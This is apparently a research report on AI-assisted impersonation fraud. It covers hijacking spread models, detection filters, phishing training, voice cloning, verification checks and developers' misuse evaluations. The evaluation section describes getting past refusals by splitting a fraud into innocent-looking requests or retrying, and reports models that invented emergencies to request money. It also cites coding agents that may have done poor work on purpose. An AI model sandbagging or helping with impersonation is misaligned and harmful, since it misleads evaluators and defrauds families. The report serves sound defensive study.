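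Those attackers mostly sent generic emails. Czybik and colleagues reported that automated personalisation multiplied clicks by 2.7. If it increased takeovers by the same factor, R would rise to about 0.31, and every 100 accounts hijacked from outside would lead to about 46 more, compared with 13 at the original rate. This would still not cause an epidemic, because R would reach 1 only if attackers became 8.6 times as effective. With the 1.8-fold gain among people with public information about them, R would be only 0.21.

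The 0.12 is a lower bound because Ho and colleagues' test misses some hijackings. The Poisson assumption also fits the data badly. It implies that successful attackers would have taken 1.06 accounts each on average, but the 17 successful attackers took at least 23, or 1.35 each. Some attackers were evidently much better than others. The best one gained an account for every 26 colleagues contacted, about 70 times the average rate. Dividing the 23 accounts by all 154 attackers gives an R of 0.15 without assuming any distribution, and lowers the required improvement to 6.7-fold. When results are this uneven, a sample of 154 may not include the rare attacker who takes dozens of accounts, and one such attacker would raise the average considerably.

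The most important gap in the data is that the researchers could not follow the 59% of recipients outside the owner's organisation. If outsiders had fallen for the emails as often as colleagues did, the attackers would have gained about 33 more accounts, and R would have been 0.36. A 2.7-fold gain would then raise it to 0.98, just below the threshold. These estimates are probably too high, since many of the outsiders were strangers to the account's owner. But the data are compatible both with personalised attacks that die out quickly and with ones that nearly sustain themselves.

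The estimate also describes attackers who wrote to an average of 271 colleagues each, with a tiny chance of success per person. An attacker who used a model to impersonate an account's owner to 20 close contacts would need to take over one in 20 of their accounts to keep the chain going. Lu's scammers had a higher success rate, though his case was probably not typical.

### Email address books

The ILOVEYOU worm spread from one address book to the next without needing to imitate anyone. In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) studied the network that such worms travel along. They collected the address books on a large university computer system and kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days. They drew a link from one user to another if the first had the second's address.

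The researchers assumed the worst case, in which a virus mails itself to everyone in each address book and infects every recipient's computer, rather than fitting their model to an outbreak. An epidemic would then reach about 9,100 users, or 54% of the network. Most of the others had no links. Only about a quarter of users had an address book that the researchers could find, so many of those at risk could catch the virus without passing it on.

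An impersonator never succeeds every time, so the shape of the network is more useful than the 54%. The average user had the addresses of only 3.4 other users, which suggests that an attacker would need to take over about 30% of contacts to keep a chain going. But people with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's. The paper's statistics imply that a user reached through someone else's address book had about 16 addresses, so the attacker would need to take over only about 6% of contacts.

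That figure does not account for how often people's contacts know each other. In the university's network, two contacts of the same user were connected about 17% of the time, ten times as often as in a random network. An attacker who takes over a woman's account and then her sister's will find their mother among the contacts in both, but can take over the mother's account only once. This overlap probably matters more for impersonation than for worms, because close relatives are the most likely to act on a request but also share the most contacts. A chain of impersonations that follows trusted ties may soon run out of new targets within one family. To get further, it would have to pass through a weaker tie, such as a former colleague, where impersonation is less likely to work.

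Newman and colleagues found that protecting a random selection of users barely reduced the size of an epidemic, whereas protecting the 10% with the largest address books almost prevented it. Two years later, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Balthrop, Forrest and a fourth researcher judged that 10% was probably too many people to protect in practice. In a network of people who had recently exchanged emails, about 87% would need protection. The researchers also noted that virus writers can change the network by taking addresses from elsewhere on the computer. An impersonator can do the same, since a hijacked account may contain a contact list, a chat history and the member lists of several groups.

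In *Email Worm Modeling and Defense*, Zou, Towsley and Gong criticise the address-book study for leaving out mailing lists, which can connect far more people, and the other addresses that worms find on a computer. These extra connections would lower the threshold. But they also argue that epidemic models of networks greatly overestimate how fast email worms spread. A slower spread would give owners and providers more time to react.

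AI assistants with access to a user's mail and contacts could let an attack spread without deceiving a person at each step. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this happening between email assistants in a controlled test that did not involve public email systems.

### When friends vouch for each other

Some services have let users who lose their password recover their account using codes sent to several friends. The user must collect enough of them to get back in. Facebook introduced such a system in 2011. An attacker who already controls the friends' accounts can collect the codes as easily as the real owner.

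Gong and Wang (2014), in *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications*, simulated how account hijacking spreads through real friendship networks from Flickr, Google+ and Twitter. In some cases an attacker who started with 1,000 hijacked accounts gained another 100,000 to 1 million.

Gong and Wang simulated attacks on real networks and did not fit their model to any record of hijackings. They assumed that everyone with at least ten friends on the service used this method of account recovery, which they call the worst scenario. In most of the simulations, owners never got their accounts back. The model also let the attacker try to trick a friend into handing over a code, with a 5% chance of success taken from an earlier test of Microsoft's version of the method.

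The usual formula for R doesn't apply here, because hijacking one friend isn't enough to take over a user's account. In the standard set-up, the attacker needed codes from three of the user's five chosen friends, which should stop most small chains early. The danger comes from people whom many users choose. When Gong and Wang limited how many users could rely on the same friend, the expected number of hijacked accounts fell by a factor of 10 to 100 in some cases.

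### A Ponzi scheme that spread by invitation

Neither of these simulations included records of who had actually deceived whom. *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2019) used similar records from Wincapita, a fraud that relied on real friends. Wincapita was a Finnish Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money. It ran from 2003 to 2008 and attracted over 10,000 members, who could join only if invited by a member who knew them personally.

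After the collapse, the police asked investors who had invited them and whom they had invited. Rantala used these interviews to identify more than 5,000 investors and reconstruct much of the network (Rantala 2016, the full working paper). Three quarters of the investors recruited nobody. The rest recruited 3.7 people on average, and one recruited 120. The most active recruiters were typically people who met many others every day through their jobs or positions, such as sales representatives, corporate managers and active members of religious communities.

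Rantala fitted a power law to the number of people each recruiter brought in, and compared the real network with simulated ones. The simulated networks had the same number of investors and the same average number of recruits, but the number each investor recruited followed a Poisson distribution. Every investor in the real network was within 15 invitations of the founder, while the simulated networks took 161 on average to reach as many people.

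Some of that difference may come from timing. Early members had years to recruit their friends, while 69% of investors joined in 2007 or in the two months of 2008 before the scheme collapsed. The simulation also left out this advantage, because it gave early and late members the same prospects.

Rantala concludes that even a weakly contagious idea can spread widely through such a network, because a power law makes the threshold vanish. The threshold vanishes only if the exponent is below 3. The exponent was 2.38 in the main sample but 3.34 in a smaller sample of investors who had contacted the police on their own initiative. Both exponents describe how many people investors recruited, which may follow a different pattern from how many people they knew.

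The data can't be used to estimate R for the scheme either. Everyone except the founder had one recruiter, so the average number of recruits per investor in the completed network must be just under 1, whether the scheme was still growing or had run out of people.

Wincapita involved no impersonation, and its recruiters had advantages that someone impersonating a friend would lack. Most people joined after their recruiter had made a profit, at least on paper, and the recruiter usually believed in the scheme. Recruiters also had a reason to persist, since they received 20% of the profits their recruits appeared to earn. The results therefore show how far a fraud can spread through real, trusted friends, and one that relied on impersonation would probably spread less far.

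A hijacker could move much faster. The typical Ponzi investor joined seven months after his recruiter, whereas the longest gap between a phishing email and the next attack in Ho and colleagues' successful cases was 17 days. A Ponzi scheme can grow slowly because its victims believe they are getting richer and have no reason to warn anyone, but an impersonation may be discovered the next time the victim talks to the real person by phone.

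### A model fitted to fraud reports

The other model based on records of real fraud doesn't include anyone's contacts. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (Tijani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides a population into five groups: people who might fall for a scam, current victims, recovered victims, active scammers and former scammers. Its equations describe how quickly people move between groups, using rates estimated from monthly fraud reports in Canadian provinces between January 2021 and March 2025.

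The model allowed for victims becoming scammers, which is the only way scams can spread like an infection in it. The estimated rate at which this happened was almost zero, with about 15,000 victims recovering for each one who joined the scammers. Nearly all new scammers came from elsewhere, so the number of victims depended on how many scammers there were and how successful they were. This resembles the proportional pattern, in which more work by attackers produces more victims and the victims don't produce further attacks.

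That does not rule out chains of impersonation, because the model does not include hijacked accounts. If a scammer used a woman's account to ask her friends for money, the model would count her as an ordinary victim, since she hasn't become a scammer herself. The Canadian reports also cover fraud in general, so a small number of chains would be hard to detect in them.

Tijani and colleagues also calculate a reproduction number, which they describe as the number of people one scammer victimises. It therefore can't be compared with the 0.12 for hijacked accounts. Their formula includes the tiny chance that a victim becomes a scammer, so it seems to measure how many further victims each victim leads to by becoming one.

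The researchers mainly conclude that disrupting scammers works better than making the public less gullible. In their model, a 1% rise in the rate at which scammers recruit new members raised the reproduction number by about 4%, while a 1% rise in people's susceptibility raised it by 1%. But the data counted only victims, not scammers. In the equations, recruitment, quitting and arrests affect the number of active scammers only through their combined total. Many combinations of the three would fit the fraud reports equally well, so the reports can't show that recruitment matters four times as much as susceptibility.

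These models can't show whether better imitation would push R above 1, because none of them used records linking each hijacked account to the one that led to it. Email and messaging companies are best placed to collect such records. They would also have to record how long each attacker controlled an account and how many of its contacts the attacker approached, since both affect R even if people are no easier to fool.

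## Which protections have been tested

A protection can act before the recipient sees a message, while she decides whether to believe it, or after it has fooled her. Researchers have tested filters on millions of stored emails and training programs on tens of thousands of employees. They have barely tested the advice that families hear most often, which is to agree on a code word.

### Filters and false alarms

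For the Braunschweig experiment, the university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter so that the phishing emails would arrive. The exemption probably made little difference, because the filter flagged one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it. They argue that filters struggle to recognise such emails by their wording because the emails read like ordinary mail. The reused sender names would have exposed the campaign, but a real attacker can change the names.

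A stricter filter would catch more phishing, but it would also flag more ordinary mail, and there is vastly more ordinary mail than phishing. Both affect how many alarms are worth checking:

*share of alarms that are real = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + ordinary emails × false-alarm rate)*

Ho and colleagues tested their detector for lateral phishing on 87.4 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent over four months. The emails included 110 known attacks, counting all messages with the same sender and subject as one. A detector that caught all 110 but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary emails would raise about 874,000 false alarms, or about 7,900 for each real attack. On average, each organisation would have to check 77 false alarms a day to find one or two attacks in four months.

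The researchers' detector found 96 of the 110 attacks (87%), including 49 that employees had not reported. It also raised 316 false alarms, fewer than four per million emails. Nearly a quarter of its alarms were real attacks.

The detector relies mainly on how obscure the linked website is and how many people receive the email. It also checks whether those people usually get the same emails. Phrases typical of phishing contributed only 6% to its decisions. The website and recipient signs remain useful when the email comes from a hijacked account, which passes every check of the sender's address.

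A careful impersonator would leave few such signs. In the attacks that the researchers used to develop the detector, 95% of the hijacked accounts had written to at least 25 people. A message asking a brother for a loan has one recipient and no link. Ho and colleagues suggested in 2019 that attacks on so few people might not be profitable, but that argument is weaker now that a model can write each message for a few cents. The 87% also covers only attacks that a user or one of the researchers' detectors identified.

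Researchers have also used language models to judge emails by what the sender seems to want. Heiding and colleagues tested early models on this task, and others built a detector on GPT-4. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) tested the GPT-4 detector on 9,369 emails from three volunteers' mailboxes, including 87 phishing emails that the researchers had planted. The detector caught 93% of the planted emails, but only about 7% of the emails it flagged were phishing. That implies more than 1,000 false alarms, or about one for every eight ordinary emails. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do much better, but they would also need a very low false-alarm rate on real mail.

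Liu and colleagues' own system, PiMRef, works out which organisation an email claims to come from and looks up that organisation's official domains. It raises an alarm if the sender's address uses a different domain and the email asks the recipient to do something. The researchers tested it on 14,672 spear-phishing emails that a language model had written to target 681 real people, but they did not send any of the emails. PiMRef caught 86%, while two widely used spam filters each caught less than 0.3%.

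In the volunteers' mailboxes, 90% of PiMRef's alarms were correct. The reported figures work out to 103 alarms, of which 10 were false and 87 were for planted emails. Without the planted emails, only 6 of 16 alarms would have been correct. In a larger test, many false alarms came from newsletters that a company had sent through another firm's domain.

PiMRef can expose a stranger posing as a colleague by checking whether an email that claims to come from inside an organisation uses that organisation's domain. When the researchers switched off this check, detection on an older collection of phishing emails fell from 91% to 65%. The check doesn't help when someone poses as a friend using a Gmail address, because a friend has no official domain to compare, or when an attacker hijacks a work account, because the domain is correct. Liu and colleagues exclude hijacked accounts from the attacks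 PiMRef addresses.

### Training employees to resist phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Everyone received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training page or to an error page with no training.

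On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Click rates depended far more on the email, ranging from 1.8% for a password notice to 30.8% for a message about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

One likely reason for the small benefit is that few people read the training pages. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users completed the material. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

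Other large studies of such training are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training did not make people more resistant and could make them more susceptible. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant effect on clicks among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so its click rate could be off by nearly three percentage points in either direction, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's.

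In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing a training page also seems to have raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers suspect that failing a test without consequences emboldens people. The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

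Reporting may help more than training people to resist. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns, and that warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group they compared, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked.

Reporting protects a company where many people get the same email, because one person's report can protect the others. If a mother receives the only copy of a message in her son's name, nobody else can report it first. But if someone hijacks the son's account and writes to 40 of his contacts, one of them may phone him and end the fraud for everyone.

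### Listening for fakes

Practice improved players' judgments in the online listening game, but only up to a point. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports that hearing examples beforehand helps only slightly and that short lessons on what to listen for bring modest gains. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that listeners' accuracy was between 60% and 80% in many studies. In one study of clips that mixed real and synthetic speech, accuracy was 16%.

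In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged whether videos were real, then judged them again in a procedure that included feedback. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one of the two sets of videos, though some people may have remembered the videos. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points. Such overconfidence could be harmful on the phone, because a mother who is sure she would know her daughter's voice may see no reason to check who is calling.

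Software does better than people in tests. The program that ran alongside the listening game classified 94.5% of clips correctly, compared with 68.7% for the players. But Müller and Choong warn that such programs often fail on cloning systems that did not appear in their training data. False alarms are a problem for software too, because most calls are genuine. If the program misjudged 5.5% of real voices, a household that received 1,000 genuine calls a year would get 55 false alarms, and might not receive any cloned calls.

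Some designs make the caller do something that voice-conversion software handles badly. In *PITCH* (2024), a company's representative asks a caller who seems suspicious to complete an audio challenge. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), the phone can screen the call before connecting it. The caller says a name and performs a random task, and software checks the response, including its timing and the speaker's identity. Detecting synthetic speech would not stop impostors who use their own voices, such as an actress who sobs into the phone.

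### Checking who is really there

People can also check the sender's identity without judging how a message sounds. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Check | Faked address or number | New account or number | Hijacked genuine account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email signed by the sender's mail server | Exposes it | No help | No help | In use |
| Caller authentication by phone companies | Exposes it | No help | No help | In use |
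| Security-code alert in a messaging app | Not applicable | No help | Sometimes | In use |
| Family code word | Works if someone asks | Works if someone asks | Works if the word isn't in the messages | Recommended |
| Calling back on a known number | Works | Works | Works through another channel | Recommended, with individual successes |

A mail server's signature shows that an email came from the domain in the sender's address, but phishers can use addresses of their own. Liu and colleagues report that only 10% of the phishing emails in one recent public collection forged the sender's address. A signature also doesn't show who was using the account. Ho and colleagues treated a valid signature as evidence that a phishing email had come from a hijacked account.

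Caller authentication lets phone companies vouch for the displayed number. It could have exposed the false numbers in the 2019 telephone experiments, but not Del Mastro's caller, who did not fake her daughter's number.

Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp give two people who chat a shared security code based on keys stored on their devices. If an attacker registers one person's account on another phone, the code changes and the app can alert the other person. A friend's new phone can trigger the same alert. Someone with 150 contacts who replace their phones every three years could see 50 harmless alerts a year and might ignore one caused by an attacker. An attacker who only links an extra device to the account may not trigger an alert at all.

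A code word tests what the caller knows, so it works even when the voice or account seems genuine. Hyun, the marketing researcher, recommends one to Arshad. According to StaySafeOnline's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*, it can stop such scams "in their tracks". Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* also favoured code words after hearing voice-cloned calls, but the experiment did not test whether code words work. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for blind and low-vision people, described a family that adopted code words after older people they knew received fake emergency calls.

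The main weakness of a safe word is that someone has to remember to ask for it. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes DeStefano, the Arizona mother, on how often people stop a desperate relative to check who it is: "more than likely, never". The caller can also prevent the question, as when Del Mastro heard the crying voice only briefly before a man ordered her not to speak.

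Families need to agree on a code word in person, because anyone who hijacks an account can search its messages. A trial could ask half of a few hundred families to choose a word, then call all of them weeks later, using a cloned voice to make a small request. The main unknown is how many people would ask for the word.

Calling back has exposed real frauds. Del Mastro discovered the fraud when she phoned her daughter, and the Arup employee when he checked with head office. Both had already paid, so these cases show that the check works but not how often people make it before paying. After a suspicious WhatsApp message, an ordinary phone call should reach the friend, but a WhatsApp call might reach whoever hijacked the account.

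### Limiting the damage

A payment delay does not require the victim to suspect anything. Del Mastro's ordeal lasted about five hours, and half of the Google users who recovered their hijacked accounts did so within 13 hours. A one-day hold on the first transfer to a new recipient would have lasted longer than both. It would also have to cover services that pay out cash within minutes, like those Del Mastro used. A scammer who knows about the hold can try to keep up the deception for another day, and a real daughter stranded abroad would have to wait for her money. These timings support using delays, but a trial comparing losses with and without them would be stronger evidence.

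Stronger logins would prevent some account hijackings. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity for all critical services and limiting what each account can access, but they did not test either measure. Scammers in Singapore steal accounts by asking for login codes, so a code that people can forward offers limited protection. A key that stays on a person's device is harder to give away. The address-book simulations suggest protecting the best-connected people first.

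Czybik and colleagues also recommend publishing less personal information that others can link to an email address, though they note that universities cannot hide every name and role. Their experiment only weakly supports this advice, because the employees with the longest profiles clicked least. It did not test the effect of removing information. Even a person who deletes her own posts can't delete what her relatives have posted about her.

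### When a real call for help sounds fake

Suspicious listeners may also doubt a real relative in an emergency. Suppose that 5 of every 100 distressed calls use a clone. A listener who judged voices as accurately as the players in the listening game would catch about three of the clones and doubt 34 of the 95 real callers. Parents should do better with a voice they know, but doubting every distressed caller would make sense only if clones were very common.

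Müller and Choong recommend that awareness campaigns address excessive distrust as well as teach people to detect fakes. But their evidence comes from clips of strangers, so it does not show how often people turn away relatives who need help.

Automatic warnings could also make it harder for some people to be believed. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) points out that cloning can let people who have lost their voice speak in one they identify with. A phone that flagged all synthetic speech would flag all their calls. Distrust of voices also affects blind people more, because they can't check a face instead. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* worried that voice checks, which blind people depend on, may be the most vulnerable to AI.

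A code word or a call-back should do less harm to trust, since a real daughter can usually pass the test. But she may forget the word after an accident, or call from a hospital phone because her own is broken. A failed check is a reason to call the hospital or someone who was with her before sending money or dismissing the call as fake.

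## What this means for misuse evaluations of models

Filters, code words and payment delays take effect only after an impersonator has chosen a target. A model's developer can act earlier by running a misuse evaluation, which tests whether, and how much, the model would help someone do harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described abilities that would lead them to add protections to a model. These mostly involve weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades human control, and none of the three companies has described such abilities for fraud.

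### Four kinds of test

In a refusal test, the tester asks for something harmful and counts how often the model declines. This test is easy to repeat for each new model, but it measures only whether the model will comply. A capability test measures whether the model can do the job, usually after the tester has disabled or bypassed its safeguards.

A model's willingness to help with misuse can differ widely from its ability to do so. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 coding agents to copy an existing website, as a phisher might. None refused, so a refusal test alone would have rated them all equally dangerous. But 16 of the 37 agents in the published results produced no working copy in five attempts, and only four, all from OpenAI, scored above 31 on a scale of similarity to the original from 0 to 100.

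One of the failures was Claude Opus 4.5, which stopped after only about 500 tokens (fragments of words). The older Opus 4 used about 370,000 and produced a working copy every time. Malloy and Tegawende say some advanced models may have recognised what the copies could be used for and done poor work on purpose. A technical fault would produce the same score, so evaluators using a capability test can mistake a hidden refusal for a lack of skill.

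An uplift study asks how much better an attacker does with the model than with the means he already has:

*uplift = success with the model − success with the best alternative*

The Braunschweig phishing trial comes close to this design because it compared emails written by models with emails written by a person, but the researchers ran the models themselves. A full uplift study would give the model to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare what the two groups achieve.

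In monitoring after release, the provider watches how people use the model and closes the accounts of those who misuse it. This is the only one of these methods that observes real criminals, but it misses anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did.

### What developers do about manipulation and fraud

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as a separate risk, rated from low to critical, as were cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, which don't include persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and through investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the policy institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025)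 that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or leave it to its rules on use.

In 2026 OpenAI brought persuasion back under another name, listing harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements, so persuasion's return probably reflects regulators' expectations more than a change of mind at the company. The definition of harmful manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, and doesn't mention fraud.

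OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

Investigating misuse after it happens can help when the operation is public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed expert community in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the campaign seems to have reached few people. But a scammer who poses as a daughter in texts to her mother leaves no website for investigators to find.

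Google has done more testing. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google also calls this level exploratory. The definition doesn't mention fraud either, though a model that persuaded thousands of people to hand over their savings might qualify.

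*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed subjects such as investments or dietary supplements with a model, while a comparison group got material without AI. The researchers measured whether the model changed people's views and choices, and how often it used manipulative tactics, both with and without instructions to manipulate. The models manipulated most when the researchers told them to, and had the least effect on health choices.

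Google has used these methods on Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends those results to more subjects and countries. But the participants were dealing with an AI, not a supposed friend. King reports that success in one subject did not predict success in another. If results don't carry over from finance to health, we can't assume they carry over to messages that impersonate a friend or relative.

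Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for persuasion or fraud. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and handles legal requirements, including the EU code, in a separate compliance framework. According to the trade publication Enterprise AI World, Anthropic has also found that using models that operate a computer in banking software might call for more monitoring and enforcement because of the risk of fraud.

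So all three companies address fraud mostly through usage rules. OpenAI's definition of severe harm helps explain why. It includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and impersonation fraud almost never does that much harm at once. The Arup transfers totaled US$25 million, a fortieth of the financial threshold, and it would take about 185,000 calls as costly as Del Mastro's to reach it. Losses spread over thousands of families don't count as one incident, however large the total. That may be a sensible way to define a catastrophe, but it means this kind of fraud could grow a great deal without ever triggering an evaluation.

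According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. That concern has little to do with persuasion, so the new version may well leave the framework's treatment of persuasion unchanged.

### Why refusal rates on single requests say little

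Many of the models that Shi and colleagues tested refused direct requests to take part in a financial deception, but all of them eventually took part. Some invented an emergency and asked for money although nobody had told them to ask for it. In one example from the paper, a model imitating someone's child tells the parent about a car accident and unpaid medical bills.

Liu and colleagues didn't have to get around any safeguards to produce their test emails. They point out that their prompts appear to request only a friendly, personal invitation, so filters that look for attempts to trick the model don't flag them. The harm depends on what the sender does with the invitation. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, too, harmless-sounding requests passed moderation that usually blocks explicit ones.

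Impersonating someone the victim knows is especially easy to split into requests that look innocent. People have good reasons to ask an assistant to tell them whom they write to most, draft a text in a relaxed family tone, or help with an awkward reply. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to its ordinary customers. But a model that accepts them could do all the work of the fraud while refusing every open request to defraud someone's mother.

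Even a high refusal rate on open requests protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again:

*chance that at least one of n requests succeeds = 1 − (refusal rate)ⁿ*

Suppose a model refuses 95% of such requests and each answer is independent of the others. Someone who sends 60 differently worded requests then has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. At a cent per request, sending them all costs 60 cents. In practice, the answers won't be independent, because a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the next. The provider may also notice the account after a dozen refusals. Refusals are probably more useful for alerting the people who monitor accounts than for blocking misuse.

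A more informative test would give testers the whole task, let them make as many requests as they like, and measure whether they end up with an imitation that works.

### What to compare a model with

The Braunschweig trial used small, open-weight models, and the best imitator in Shi and colleagues' chats was also small and open-weight. This changes what counts as uplift for a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service.

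In the chats, access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have added nothing for an impersonator. Claude passed as the real person 25% of the time, which looks worrying by itself, but someone with the same messages could have trained the small Llama model for under $5 and passed 44% of the time.

In the Braunschweig study, 5.9% of people with public information clicked on generic emails and 10.4% clicked on emails written by the small open models. If a stronger closed model got 15% of them to click, its uplift would be about 9 points over the generic emails but less than 5 points over the open models. Google uses both kinds of comparison. It defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

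The second comparison is fair to a single company but misleading about the industry as a whole. If ten models are released one after another and each raises the success rate of fraud by two percentage points over the last, every developer can truthfully report that its model added very little, even though together they added 20 points. Google concedes a related point, that some protections do much less good unless all developers adopt them.

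A fixed reference date avoids this. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A fraud evaluation could report two numbers, the uplift over a fixed year and the uplift over the best current open-weight model. The gap between them would show how much of the damage is already beyond any closed developer's control. Developers of open-weight models need the first number most, since they can't withdraw a model or monitor its use after release.

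### Whose reactions to measure

Strangers are the easiest people to recruit, but their ratings mislead in two opposite ways. They overrate imitations because they don't know the person being imitated. In the test by Guo and colleagues, strangers preferred one of the imitations to the volunteer's own replies, but the volunteer's friends did not. Strangers also make an imitation look less dangerous than it is, because they don't know the friend whose name it uses, and using a friend's name worked very well in the Indiana experiment. These errors may not cancel out, and evaluators can't correct for them without also testing acquaintances.

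Guo and colleagues' test included friends but excluded the volunteer's immediate relatives, the people a family-emergency scam would target.

The behaviour an evaluation measures matters as much as its choice of participants. Clicks and stated intentions are not losses. Doubling the clicks doubles the losses only if the extra people who click are as likely to pay as the others, and they may be the hesitant ones who back out at the next step. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study need not predict behaviour outside it.

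### An evaluation with four measurements

A better evaluation would cover the whole attack, measuring how accurately the model infers relationships, how often its imitation fools people who know the person being impersonated, how many people comply with the request, and how much each attempt costs.

To test how well a model infers close ties, evaluators would first ask volunteers to name the people whose requests they would act on without checking. Using only public data, the model would then predict, say, the five people closest to each volunteer. Its score would be the share of those names that are right. The baseline would be a simple program that counts comments and shared photos, since such counting already worked fairly well in 2013. The test has to use whole friend lists, with a hundred or more names, because even a low error rate produces many wrong names on a long list.

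Evaluators would measure the pass rate in chats with the volunteers' own relatives, friends and colleagues, similar to the study by Shi and colleagues. They would repeat the test with different amounts of material, from public posts alone to a full message archive, since attackers differ mostly in what they have managed to steal. More material doesn't always improve the imitation. When Guo and colleagues added older and older messages, the similarity between the imitation's text and the volunteer's rose up to about eight years back, then levelled off and declined slightly. Evaluators should also report the real person's pass rate, because judges doubt real people too.

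Measuring compliance requires an experiment with several kinds of sender. Each participant would get the same small request from a stranger, a real friend, or an imitation of a friend produced by a person, an open-weight model or the model under test. The stranger condition would show how often the request succeeds without existing trust, and the real friend condition would show the highest rate an imitation could be expected to reach. The human imitation would show what attackers could do before models existed.

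This takes more people than most of the studies so far have had. For the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula is:

*people per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 20% takes about 290 people per group, or 1,450 for all five senders. Google's studies of manipulation had more than 10,000 participants, so recruiting that many individuals is feasible. Finding 1,450 pairs of people who both agree to take part would be much harder.

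The cost per attempt should include human work and failed attempts as well as computing. Some of this cost arises only once for each person imitated, so the attacker can spread it over everyone that person knows. In published studies, Casoria and Romano's profiles cost 16 cents each, the training in the chat study less than $5, and each reply by the Illinois system about four cents. At those rates, sending ten replies to each target would cost up to about $5.60 for the first target and 40 cents for each further one. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different systems and leave out the cost of obtaining the private messages.

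The measurements fit together in one formula:

*cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ (share of inferred ties that are real × compliance rate)*

The following example is invented, and for simplicity the attacker already knows who the friend is.

| Who sends the request | Cost per attempt | Compliance rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model, as a stranger | $0.50 | 8% | $6.25 |
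| A person imitating the friend | $30 | 30% | $100 |
| An open-weight model imitating the friend | $0.50 | 26% | $1.92 |
| The tested model imitating the friend | $0.50 | 28% | $1.79 |

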